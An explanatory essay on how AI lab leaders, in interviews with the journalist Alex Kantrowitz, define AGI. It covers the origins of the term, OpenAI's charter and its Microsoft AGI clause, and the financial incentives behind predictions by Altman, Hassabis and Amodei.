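# Alex Kantrowitz on what AI lab leaders mean by AGI and whether their claims are credible

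## Alex Kantrowitz, Big Technology and the term AGI

Alex Kantrowitz is an independent technology journalist who writes the newsletter Big Technology and hosts a podcast of the same name. He has interviewed the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) and Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind). He often asks them what they mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI), when they expect it and how they will pay for it. AGI roughly means AI that matches or exceeds humans across most or all mental tasks, but researchers have never agreed on a more exact definition or a test. The company heads' answers matter because investors and governments act on them.

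Kantrowitz covered the large technology companies for BuzzFeed News before going independent in 2020. That year he also published *Always Day One*, a book about how those companies run. His interviewees include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Larry Ellison of Oracle, according to Freethink's *Technology expert tells us why the AI “doomer” narrative is all wrong*, an interview with Kantrowitz that first ran on Big Think. By his own count, his newsletter, Big Technology, had over 161,000 subscribers in April 2026. He publishes it on Substack, where subscriber counts include both free and paying readers.

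On the podcast, Kantrowitz alternates between long interviews and a weekly discussion of the news with the writer Ranjan Roy. He gives his own opinions in the discussions with Roy, but mostly asks questions in the interviews. For example, in *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics* (Kantrowitz, 2025), an interview on stage at Google's developer conference, he asked Hassabis whether scale (more computing power, more data, larger models) was "still the star" or only "a supporting actor". When told that progress needed both scale and new ideas, he asked whether most of the improvement was coming from scale. Later he asked Hassabis whether Google DeepMind was trying to cause an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems improve themselves. Interviewing Google's leaders at its own event probably limits how hard any host can push, but he did follow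 up when an answer was vague.

In asking those questions, Kantrowitz doesn't assert that Google wants an intelligence explosion or that scale has stopped working. His headlines don't necessarily state his own opinions either. "Rivian CEO: Robotics Is Progressing Much Faster Than You Think", published on October 16, 2026, gives the opinion of the carmaker's CEO. Four days earlier, Kantrowitz asked in a headline whether AI can keep growing exponentially, then let two analysts from the research firm SemiAnalysis argue that it can. His own opinions are in the columns he signs alone, his introductions to interviews and his remarks when others interview him.

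### Where the term came from

The term AGI grew out of dissatisfaction with AI research. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, some computer scientists thought their field had narrowed to building programs for single tasks, the best known being Deep Blue, the chess system that beat Garry Kasparov. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term as an attempt to return to the field's original goal of broadly capable, humanlike machines. According to InTechnology, a podcast from the chipmaker Intel, the AI entrepreneur Peter Voss coined the term with two other people.

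The people who took up the term were outsiders at the time. In his September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, George Musser quotes one of them, Ben Goertzel, recalling that anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was taken for "a nutcase". Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research in those years but outside that group, heard the term as a pejorative because it divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time on narrow problems. She points out that some of the narrow work, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped the whole field advance.

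Two changes since then have made the term harder to use. First, its scope shrank. Older tests of machine intelligence involved physical tasks. One proposed test, often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, required a machine to walk into a stranger's house and make a pot of coffee. Robots kept struggling with doorknobs and laundry, and Mitchell says that common definitions of AGI then dropped the physical world, first to cover only mental tasks and later to cover whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

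The other change is that people began to treat generality and superhuman ability as the same thing. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence, which is AI that clearly outperforms the best humans. He treats the two as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next) were barely articulate, but he counts them as general because people could ask them about almost anything. By that definition, AGI had arrived by 2023, when he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig announced it in an essay. Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, disagrees. He thinks a truly intelligent system would learn far more from far less text and would not need vast computing power to answer a simple query. The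 two men differ over whether "general" describes the range of things a system can do or the way it comes to do them.

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI systems on how well they perform, from "Emerging" through "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman", and separately on whether they are narrow or general. They rated ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as "emerging AGI", meaning about equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better across a wide range of nonphysical tasks. This scheme improves on a single yes-or-no line. But the researchers did not specify which tasks to use, or how many of them a system must handle to count as general, and people disagree on those points. The psychologist Alison Gopnik holds that general intelligence does not exist in humans or machines, because different problems call for different abilities that can work against each other.

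### OpenAI's definition and its loose words

The most quoted definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is more concrete than "human-level", but nearly all of its terms are open to interpretation.

"Most" in OpenAI's definition could refer to occupations, hours worked or wages paid, and the choice can decide whether a system qualifies. If desk work made up 45 percent of the hours worked in a country and earned 60 percent of the wages, a system that beat people at every desk job and could do nothing else would meet the definition by wages but not by hours. "Economically valuable work" is also hard to measure because prices change. If AI makes translation almost free, translation will account for a smaller share of spending, and the work that still pays well will tend to be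 work AI does badly. Unless somebody fixes the list of jobs and their value in advance, the definition will become harder to meet as the systems improve. Read strictly, OpenAI's wording also includes physical work such as nursing and plumbing, which the computer-only definitions leave out.

"Outperform" could mean doing work better, faster or more cheaply. After using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Goertzel told Musser that it did nothing he couldn't do himself, but did it faster. Whether that counts as outperforming him depends on what an employer wants. "Humans" might mean typical workers or the best specialists. "Highly autonomous" might describe a system that works alone for an hour or one that runs a department for a year without supervision.

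Altman has used the term more loosely than the charter does. In a 2024 interview, he said he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time" and expected that he and his interviewer would not agree even on the year it arrived. This view is reasonable for a gradual technology, but it is awkward for a company whose stated goal is AGI, because it leaves outsiders unable to check whether the company has reached it.

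The vagueness of the term matters because investment and policy depend on it. Musser credits the idea of AGI with steering trillions of dollars of investment. *The AGI Mythology*, a critical account from the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, describes today's chatbots as brilliant marketing for something larger, because AI firms point to them as proof that big, unexpected advances are close. On this account, labs are asking investors to pay for what they may build later as well as what they sell now. OpenAI and Microsoft even agreed on a definition of AGI in terms of profits. The definition also matters to lawmakers because some official strategies refer to AGI, and Mitchell notes that changing it could change how those policies apply.

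### Meaning, motive and truth

In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there". *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a report from the AGI Society, an organisation of AGI researchers, notes that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence.

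Simply believing or dismissing a claim like that mixes up three questions: what the speaker means by AGI, whether the speaker has a reason to overstate, and whether the claim is true. The meaning has to be settled first, because otherwise there is no definite claim to check. Brockman is right if AGI means a system that can attempt almost any task put to it in words, though such systems have existed for several years, but he is wrong if it means a system that learns as efficiently as Bach wants.

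Motive is a separate issue. Huang sells the chips that AI companies buy and Brockman helps run one of those companies, so both gain if people believe them. That is a good reason to give little weight to their word alone, but it has no bearing on an outside group's test results and doesn't show that the claim is false. A scientist with no financial stake can still be sincerely wrong about a date. Kantrowitz asks lab leaders about all three issues, sometimes within one interview, and an answer about one often doesn't settle the other two.

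### What kind of skeptic Kantrowitz is

Kantrowitz made his bluntest remarks in the interview that Freethink reprinted, which took place after ChatGPT had made large language models familiar. "AI cannot really generalize beyond its training data," he said, and he did not expect it to come up with new schools of thought. He saw little reason to fear for jobs and a very low chance that AI would destroy the world anytime soon. He explained the spread of such fears by saying, "Fear sells." He also thought big technology companies benefit from these fears, because they can afford the compliance departments that new rules would require, while smaller rivals would struggle.

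The claim about generalization has not held up well. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems) in which a system has to explore an unfamiliar environment and work out the goal without instructions. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on it in the standard setup. The model scored 99.9 percent in a setup that preserved its reasoning between steps. These results contradict his unqualified claim, but part of his remark still holds, because solving such puzzles isn't the same as founding a school of thought. His argument about who benefits from fear concerns motive, so benchmark scores can't confirm or refute it.

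By May 21, 2025, in his introduction to the Hassabis and Brin interview, his tone was more careful. He wrote that the industry was facing questions about how much better the models could get and whether any path led to AGI, "a term some would rather let die due to overuse". He was reporting that complaint, not endorsing it. He has also hosted Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, on the Big Technology Podcast episode *Is AI Scaling Dead?*, which was billed as a "reality check". Inviting Marcus shows that Kantrowitz takes the question seriously, but not how he would answer it.

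In his signed columns from autumn 2026, Kantrowitz instead questions whether investment in AI will pay off. On October 2, writing about Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public, he called the moment a "collective leap of faith" and warned that the markets depend on "the AI story fulfilling its potential". He thought that week's events had shown how tenuous this could be. On November 19, after the sale, he called it the most successful ever and added that the hard part was now beginning. Someone could hold these doubts while believing that the models are extraordinary, and Kantrowitz seems close to that position himself. On October 27, he and Marty Swant introduced a guide to AI in business by describing a technology that could transform how business works.

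His views on the dangers of AI have changed more, so the date matters when quoting him on AI risk. In his column of October 30, 2026, he asked why everyone is waiting for an "inevitable" AI-driven catastrophe. "The disaster will happen first, then the action to prevent it," he wrote beneath the headline, and he called this order of events backwards. The column doesn't contradict the earlier interview, because someone can expect a disaster and still think that AI is very unlikely to destroy the world. But he had once attributed fear of AI largely to the fact that fear sells, and now he was complaining that nobody was acting on it.

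Kantrowitz is interested in who gains from a story and how much money depends on it, but he doesn't reject AGI as an idea, as sociologist Alex Hanna and linguist Emily Bender do in *The Myth of AGI* (2025). They call AGI "a vague signifier" whose definitions mostly suit the people selling it, and they see it as a way for technology executives to collect investment while avoiding accountability. They would respond to a prediction of AGI by asking what social or political problem the speaker wants to paper over, whereas Kantrowitz asks the speaker for a date and treats the answer as one that could be right.

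## What lab leaders tell Kantrowitz AGI means

Hassabis, Altman and Amodei have given Kantrowitz incompatible views on the term AGI. Hassabis wants to keep the term and reserve it for something far beyond today's chatbots. Altman has suggested agreeing that AGI already came and went, and defining superintelligence more carefully. Amodei would rather drop both terms. Each has a reasonable argument, but their positions differ in how far an outsider could check a claim and how easily the speaker could change the standard later.

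### Hassabis's high bar

At Google's developer conference in May 2025, Kantrowitz told Hassabis that some people in AI wanted to stop saying AGI because it was "so overused as to be meaningless", and asked why Hassabis still thought the term important. Hassabis replied that people were confusing two standards. One is what a typical person can do. He thought a system at that level would matter a great deal for the economy and for products, and suggested calling it "typical human intelligence". The other, which he calls AGI, is whatever the human brain can do "as an architecture".

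Hassabis uses "architecture" to mean the design that all human brains share. Einstein, Mozart and Marie Curie had the same kind of brain as everyone else, so their work shows what that design makes possible. He starts from the brain because it is the only evidence we have that general intelligence can exist. An AGI would have to match the range of what the best humans in history did. Unlike OpenAI's standard of "economically valuable work", this one has the advantage of not shifting when wages and prices change.

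The two published versions of Hassabis's answer differ on the lower standard. In the text Kantrowitz edited, Hassabis describes it as doing what 90 percent of humans can't do, but in The Singju Post's transcript, he describes it as doing what about 90 percent of humans can do. The transcript is probably right, because only that version describes what a typical person can do.

Hassabis also proposed a test of consistency. The chatbots of 2025 could do thousands of things, but anyone could find an obvious flaw in one within minutes, such as a high school maths problem it got wrong or a simple game it couldn't play. He said a team of experts should need a couple of months to find an obvious flaw in a true AGI.

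This is the closest any of the three men has come to giving Kantrowitz a usable test for AGI. An outside group could hire experts, give them two months with a system and publish what they found. The group would first have to decide what counts as an obvious flaw and whether the company may fix flaws during the trial. Even then, a pass would only show that the system was dependable, not that it had original ideas, and a brilliant but erratic system could fail.

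Kantrowitz didn't ask who would run such a test. He next asked Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, whether one company would reach AGI and win outright. Brin called AGI "a little bit of a spectrum" and "not a completely precise thing", a looser idea than the one Hassabis had just described. Neither Kantrowitz nor Hassabis remarked on the difference, though Hassabis then said that the field needed to agree on a definition. Kantrowitz asked only one more question about the definition, which was whether AGI must have emotions. Hassabis thought that it would need to understand them, but that imitating them would be a design choice.

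### Altman's proposal to move on

Kantrowitz interviewed Altman at OpenAI's headquarters that December for *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win, AI Personalization, Infrastructure Math* (Kantrowitz, 2025). He raised AGI at the very end, reminding Altman that he had said on an earlier podcast that the forthcoming GPT-5 was smarter than people in almost every way. Kantrowitz asked, "Isn't that AGI?" and, if not, whether the term had become meaningless.

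Altman said the models were extremely smart in terms of "raw horsepower" but couldn't notice that they were unable to do a task, work out how to learn it and get it right the next day. Toddlers can do this, he said, and he considered it "an important part of what we need to build". He thought almost everyone would agree that a model as intelligent as the existing ones that also had this ability was "very AGI-like". But he added that many people would call the existing models AGI without it. He didn't answer yes or no, and concluded that the term was "very underdefined".

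He then proposed that everyone agree that AGI "kind of went whooshing by" without changing the world much so far. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* presented this as a claim, but it was closer to a suggestion for ending an argument, since Altman also called the present a "fuzzy period" in which people disagree about whether AGI exists. He had already guessed in December 2024, as TIME reported, that AGI would come sooner than most people expected "and it will matter much less".

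Altman offered a "candidate definition" of superintelligence: "when a system can do a better job being president of the United States", heading a major company or directing a huge research laboratory than any human could, even one with AI to help. The last condition comes from chess. For a time after Deep Blue, a human and a program playing together could beat a program alone, but programs later improved so much that the human partner only made them worse. He thought superintelligence was "a long way off" and said he would love to have "a cleaner definition this time around".

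The definition is clearer than most because it specifies particular jobs and whom the system must beat. But it is harder to test than skill at chess, where every game has a result and players can repeat the contest thousands of times. Nobody can run the same presidency twice, once with a human and once with a machine, and voters disagree about what a good president is. Company profits and scientific results are easier to compare, though a fair trial could take years. Altman didn't say who would judge, and Kantrowitz, who was out of time, ended the interview without challenging the proposal.

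Altman has also changed his standards often. Around the start of Donald Trump's second term, Sherwood News quoted him saying that many people would call an AI "AGI-ish" if they could hire it as a great remote software engineer. He admitted that he had no "deep, precise answers". In September 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that he would call a system superintelligent once it could make scientific discoveries that humans can't make on their own, which he thought would become very plausible in "another couple of years". Three months later, he told Kantrowitz that superintelligence meant outperforming a president who has AI help.

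OpenAI's leaders also stopped treating AGI as something in the past. In April 2026, Brockman told Kantrowitz in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that text models were "going to go to AGI". In August, Altman told Heath (2026) in *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* that OpenAI was "not quite yet" there. These remarks make sense only if the speakers have a higher standard in mind than the one supposedly met in 2025. By September, according to Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Brockman was calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which no outsider could check.

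### Hassabis's reply

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Kantrowitz asked Hassabis whether he agreed with Altman's proposal. "I'm sure he does wish that, but absolutely not," Hassabis answered (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*). He objected to turning AGI into "a marketing term for commercial gain" and said it had always had a scientific definition. This is hard to reconcile with his remark eight months earlier that the field needed to agree on a definition.

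He restated his standard for AGI as all the cognitive abilities that humans have, "and I mean all". Solving a mathematical conjecture wouldn't be enough, because an AGI should be able to come up with an important new one. It should also be able to invent a theory like general relativity, or a new genre of art rather than a pastiche. He thought the systems of that time were nowhere near this, no matter how many of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems they solved.

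Altman had told Kantrowitz something similar in December. He expected people using AI to make important discoveries within five years, but said that models able to find their own questions felt "further off". He didn't think the tool was any less valuable if a human asked the question. The two men agreed on much of what AI couldn't yet do, but disagreed about whether it had to do those things to count as AGI.

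Kantrowitz objected that many people would call a system that did everything on Hassabis's list superintelligent. "Of course not," Hassabis said, because individual humans had managed such things. He would keep the word superintelligence for abilities that no human brain has, such as thinking in 14 dimensions or taking in data directly from weather satellites. Kantrowitz's objection is stronger than this answer suggests, because no single person has had the abilities of Einstein, Mozart and an Olympic athlete. A system that had them all would only equal the best human in each field, but it would be far more capable overall than anyone who has ever lived.

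Kantrowitz also asked about a remark that seemed to conflict with such a high bar. Hassabis had been asked on Google DeepMind's own podcast whether the company had anything close to AGI, and he had named Nano Banana, an image generator. He explained to Kantrowitz, using the company's video generator Veo as an example, that a model needs some grasp of how liquids and objects behave to produce a realistic scene, and that an AGI would need that grasp to make long-term plans in the real world. This is a fair argument that such models have one ingredient of AGI, but it doesn't show that they are close to meeting his full standard.

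Outsiders, not Google, would decide whether an AI had met much of that standard. Physicists, for example, would judge a new theory of physics by testing its predictions. But the verdict might take decades, especially in art. Hassabis could also still change which abilities the standard includes. At Davos he included physical skill and pointed to the elite athletes attending the event. In May he had said only that an AGI must understand the physical world and be able to make robots work. His standard has changed less than Altman's, and it has become stricter, which makes it harder for Google to claim success.

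A high bar for AGI also makes it harder for OpenAI to claim success. Sources' *Davos kicks off the AI turf war* described an industry that had decided to "gang up on OpenAI", with Hassabis and Amodei praising each other on stage. Hassabis is Altman's competitor, and his complaint about Altman's marketing should be read with that in mind, but it doesn't make his definition any worse.

### Amodei's objection to the word

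When Kantrowitz met Amodei at Anthropic's headquarters in July 2025, he said Amodei seemed to have the shortest timeline of any major lab leader and asked why anyone should believe it. He didn't ask him to define AGI. Amodei replied that the answer depended on what one means by a timeline. In the transcript from The Singju Post (2025), he calls AGI and superintelligence "totally meaningless" terms that sound like marketing, "designed to activate people's dopamine", and says he never uses them in public. He is particularly scornful of company leaders who say they have achieved AGI and are moving on to superintelligence. Altman made a very similar proposal to Kantrowitz five months later.

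Amodei prefers to talk about "the exponential", by which he means that every few months companies produce a better model by investing in more computing power, more data and new kinds of training. His best argument is that people who watch for an end point will misjudge this kind of growth. If something doubles every six months, two years before it reaches a given level it is only one-sixteenth of the way there. Most of the change comes at the end, when there is little time left to prepare. As evidence of rapid progress, he said that scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, had risen from about 3 percent to between 72 and 80 percent in 18 months.

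Outsiders can check a benchmark score, and Amodei also said what would prove him wrong. He saw a 20 to 25 percent chance that models would stop improving within two years, and said his warnings would then look "totally silly". But a claim of exponential progress needs a measure. A test score can't keep doubling, because it stops at 100 percent. Anthropic's revenue, which he also cited, has no such limit, but it measures what customers buy and only indirectly what the models can do. Unless he commits to one measure, he could always point to whichever one is still rising.

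He still uses thresholds. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* he used the term "powerful AI". In January 2025 he wrote of AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things", and in a 2026 essay he described powerful AI as able to do "most or all jobs". These descriptions are close to what many people mean by AGI, and they leave the same questions open, such as how many things "almost all" covers and who decides.

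Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing About ‘AGI’?* reports that Altman, Amodei, the head of Salesforce and others had distanced themselves from the term. It suggests a less flattering reason for this, arguing that large language models can't reach AGI. That explanation may fit others, but it doesn't fit Amodei well, because he was rejecting the word while predicting faster progress than most of his rivals did.

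Kantrowitz moved on to whether larger models were bringing diminishing returns, without asking what should replace the term. Later he said "AGI" himself, tried "super powerful AGI" and settled on "whatever human level intelligence is what we're all talking about". Amodei answered the question without correcting him.

### Whether an AGI must keep learning

The lack of continual learning, the gap Altman described in December, had already come up in the Amodei interview. Kantrowitz quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had called it "a huge, huge problem" that models are stuck with the abilities they have when training ends. Amodei replied that ten million Nobel Prize-winning biologists who could never read another textbook would still make a lot of breakthroughs. He also pointed out that models take in new information during a conversation, and he saw no technical reason why they couldn't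 hold 100 million words at once, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. He conceded that this would fill many of the gaps but not all, because the underlying model might not change.

Kantrowitz told Hassabis more bluntly that the models have "goldfish brain". Hassabis accepted the criticism and said nobody had yet found a way for large models to update themselves as they are used. He considers learning almost the defining feature of AGI, because "general" means being able to learn in any domain.

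Amodei and Hassabis could both be right, because Amodei was talking about the effects of AI and Hassabis about what counts as AGI. Ten million tireless AI biologists that never learned anything new might transform medicine and put many human researchers out of work, but they wouldn't be AGI by Hassabis's definition. A government that waited for AGI as he defines it before preparing for those effects could therefore start too late.

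## Commercial reasons for lab leaders to talk about AGI

Hassabis and Amodei have both complained that AGI has become a marketing term. Much of what the term helps to sell doesn't exist yet. A lab has to pay for a model before the model earns anything, so it needs investors who will pay for what AI might become. A leader who says AGI is close gives them a reason to invest more.

Amodei described the first part of this to Kantrowitz in July 2025, using the example of an imaginary lab that each year sells the model it trained the year before and spends far more on training the next one. He made up round numbers for the example and said they were not Anthropic's.

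| Year | Revenue from the previous year's model | Spending on the next model | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $100 million | $100 million loss |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | $800 million loss |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | $8 billion loss |

Amodei argued that the losses are misleading because each model earns back twice what it cost. But by the end of 2025 Anthropic would have spent $8.9 billion of investors' money, and it would then need an even larger sum from investors betting on the next model.

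Ravi Mhatre of Lightspeed Ventures, who led a $3.5 billion investment in Anthropic in early 2025, told Kantrowitz how he priced it. He reasoned that AI capable of office work could open up a market of $15 trillion to $20 trillion, then worked backwards to judge whether paying $60 billion or $100 billion for the company could still bring a good return. With a method like this, a small change in the estimated chance of success changes the price a lot. Suppose a lab would be worth $1 trillion if its AI could do most office work and $20 billion if it couldn't. An investor who gives the first outcome a 4 percent chance should value the lab at about $59 billion, while one who gives it an 8 percent chance should value it at about $98 billion.

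Early investors in an AI lab have little to judge except its founders. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive and one of Anthropic's first investors, told Kantrowitz that at that level "you have essentially no data", so he had to decide based on the people. The AI Now Institute argues that presenting AGI as always near sustains investment in the computing power that the largest companies need.

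### How much a motive should count

How much to discount lab leaders' predictions because of this motive depends on how often they would say the same thing if those predictions were false. Suppose a lab leader would predict AGI within a few years 95 percent of the time if the prediction were true and 80 percent of the time if it were false. Someone who first gave the prediction a 50 percent chance of being true should raise that only to about 54 percent after hearing the leader make it. If a disinterested expert would make the same prediction 60 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent of the time if it were false, the same listener should go from 50 to 75 percent. The motive makes the leader's statement weak evidence for the prediction, but it isn't a reason to think the prediction less likely than before the leader spoke.

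A commercial motive doesn't show that lab leaders are insincere either. People who expect AI to be enormously important are more likely to start AI companies, so the belief may have come before the financial interest. Amodei's did. He saw speech recognition improve smoothly with more data and computing power while working at the Chinese search company Baidu, years before Anthropic existed. He could still be wrong about how far the trend will go.

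### Anthropic's revenue and losses

For his July 2025 profile of Amodei in Big Technology, Kantrowitz did more than two dozen interviews with Amodei and his friends, colleagues and competitors. Investors then valued Anthropic at $61 billion. Its annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) had risen from $1.4 billion in March to nearly $4.5 billion in July, but Kantrowitz expected the company to lose about $3 billion that year. It had raised nearly $20 billion and was in talks to raise up to $5 billion more. Most of its revenue came from businesses that built its models into their own products, so he thought the company's success would depend on the technology itself.

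Kantrowitz wrote about Anthropic's discussion of self-improving AI that "some of this theoretical talk clearly helps Anthropic market its services", but he added that the models now wrote code well enough that the talk "no longer feels completely insane". He also raised the possibility that progress levels off and investors suffer a historic wipeout, which he thought believers in AI don't like to discuss.

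In the accompanying interview, Kantrowitz asked Amodei whether he simply showed investors the scaling laws (the observation that models improve predictably with scale) and asked for money. According to The Singju Post, Amodei replied that he sold efficiency, arguing that Anthropic was the better investment if it could do for $100 million what others did for $1 billion. This pitch is more modest than a promise of AGI, and investors can partly check it by comparing models and budgets. But it still depends on a forecast, because efficiency at building models is worth tens of billions of dollars only if customers keep buying better models.

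When Kantrowitz brought up the expected $3 billion loss, Amodei answered with the example in the table. He added that a lab that stopped investing in new models would probably still have a viable business from its existing ones. Kantrowitz asked what would happen if free models then caught up and customers switched. Amodei called open source "a red herring", because free models still cost money to run and what matters is whether a rival's model is better. That is a fair point about open source, but it strengthens Kantrowitz's objection, because if customers follow the best model, a lab that stops training will lose them to any rival that keeps going.

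Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public showed revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. At an annual rate, that is about 15 times the July 2025 figure, so people who invested because of Amodei's forecasts were paying for growth that did arrive. But quarterly revenue growth fell from 144 percent to 47 percent, and the company returned to an operating loss, of $567 million. The net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly from an accounting charge on debt that can convert into shares.

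Anthropic's commitments have grown too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports purchase and lease commitments equal to about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, excluding an estimated $150 billion or more in payments for computing. Anthropic needs investors' confidence in its future growth at least as much as it did in 2025, even though its revenue is now far higher.

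### How OpenAI would pay for $1.4 trillion of infrastructure

OpenAI's spending commitments were larger relative to its revenue when Kantrowitz interviewed Altman in December 2025. The company had committed to about $1.4 trillion of data centers and other infrastructure and expected revenue of about $20 billion that year. Kantrowitz also cited reports that it would lose about $120 billion before becoming profitable in 2028 or 2029. He asked Altman to lay out "once and for all how those numbers are going to work".

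Ma (2025) reported that Brad Gerstner, an investor who hosts his own podcast, had asked Altman the same question about seven weeks earlier, using a revenue figure of $13 billion. Altman replied, "We're doing well more revenue than that." He gave Kantrowitz a fuller answer, saying that people are bad at picturing exponential growth, that OpenAI would spend the money over a very long period, and that its revenue had grown slightly faster than its computing power, which had roughly tripled in a year. He thought OpenAI would have twice the revenue if it had twice the computing power. He expected training costs to keep rising but to become a smaller share of the total as more people used the models.

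Altman gave no schedule for the spending, so nobody could check the calculation. If OpenAI spread it evenly over eight years, it would come to $175 billion a year. Revenue of $20 billion would have to triple twice to reach that, and the company would still have to pay its staff and other costs. This is possible, but only if growth stays very fast for several years. In *I Spoke With Sam Altman*, Kantrowitz suggested that a slowdown from exponential to linear growth could be a red flag. He also noted Altman's remark that there were "checkpoints along the way", which gave OpenAI some flexibility if its timing or calculations were slightly wrong.

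Kantrowitz then asked about debt, which lenders usually offer against predictable income. Altman answered that someone was bound to get value out of the infrastructure. Kantrowitz pointed out that it might be a buyer who got the data centers cheaply after progress stalled, while the original backers lost money. Altman said he would happily bet the company on the models getting much better. He added that even if the models stopped improving that day, businesses had barely begun to use what they could already do.

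If Altman was right about that, OpenAI could earn a great deal without ever reaching AGI. He didn't estimate how much, though, and Kantrowitz replied that many businesses reported no return from the AI they had tried. Neither man mentioned AGI in this part of the interview. Altman defended the spending by forecasting rising demand, so a critic who listens only for the word AGI would miss the claim that mattered most to investors. They had reason to listen, because early talks reportedly valued the company at $830 billion (Fortune, 2025).

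### The AGI clause

For several years, OpenAI also had a direct contractual interest in the term "AGI". Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and put in more than $13 billion over the next six years. In return, it received rights only to what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". According to the programmer Simon Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), under the original terms Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI.

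OpenAI alone could decide when it had achieved AGI. An early declaration would benefit OpenAI by freeing it from obligations to Microsoft, its largest backer, while Microsoft would benefit from a late declaration or none. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. According to Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, Wired also reported that people inside OpenAI debated whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress would make it harder for the company to declare AGI. If so, the debate over how to measure AI was partly about OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

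The charter's definition was too loose to settle a dispute over that much money. In December 2024, The Information reported that under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The systems didn't need to have earned those profits yet, so the two companies could still have argued about a forecast. The test was also a poor measure of ability because it depended on profit. A mediocre system with a billion paying customers might pass, while a brilliant one that OpenAI gave away would not.

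In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft took a 27 percent stake in OpenAI and kept access to its models until 2032, including any that counted as AGI. This reduced the conflict, because Microsoft had less to lose from a declaration and would gain as a shareholder if OpenAI became more valuable. But Microsoft's exclusive rights would still end with AGI, so the companies still had some reason to disagree about when it arrived.

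The panel was in place two months later, when Altman suggested to Kantrowitz that AGI had gone "whooshing by". A podcast remark couldn't trigger the clause, and nothing in the interview suggests that he meant it to. Still, Kantrowitz missed an opportunity by not asking about the contract, because it was the one place where OpenAI would have had to defend a claim of AGI before independent judges.

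In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced new terms with OpenAI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's license would run to 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison took this to be the end of the AGI clause, and Brockman confirmed it that September at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Siegler recounts that when Brockman was asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. OpenAI had lost one reason to declare AGI early, but it could now use the word in public without having to satisfy a panel or affecting Microsoft's rights. Because such a claim now has fewer consequences for OpenAI, it is also weaker evidence that the company has reached AGI.

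### Warnings and retreats

Companies can also gain from warning about AI. David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, accuses Amodei of using fear of the technology to bring in rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Kantrowitz had made a similar argument about large companies in general. The left-leaning AI Now Institute argues that warnings of catastrophe make flawed systems look all-powerful and so encourage people to adopt them.

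Amodei gets angry when people call him a doomer who wants to slow AI down. He told Kantrowitz that his father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from about 50 percent to about 95 percent within a few years. He said he understands the harm delay can do, and that he warns about the risks "so that we don't have to slow down". He also argued that the people attacking him had far more money at stake in AI than he did. That may be true in dollars, but nearly all of Anthropic's business depends on its models, while Google and Nvidia sell other things. His father's death helps answer the charge that he doesn't want progress, but it is a weaker response to the charge that his warnings help his company.

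Amodei answered the second charge in an August 2026 post on X, which Kahn (2026) describes in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* He wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favor smaller ones, and that many of the rules it has backed exempt smaller companies or less capable models. If this is true, it is evidence against Sacks's version of the charge, and anyone can check it by reading the rules. Amodei also wrote that "by far the most accurate criticism" of AI companies was that they hadn't yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world. He preferred this criticism to complaints about "messaging and marketing".

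He is right that this is the better criticism, because people can check whether a company has helped cure a disease but can't know what its chief executive is thinking. But the two complaints are connected, because a company can raise money on a promise years before anyone finds out whether it will deliver, and until then investors have little evidence except the company's word.

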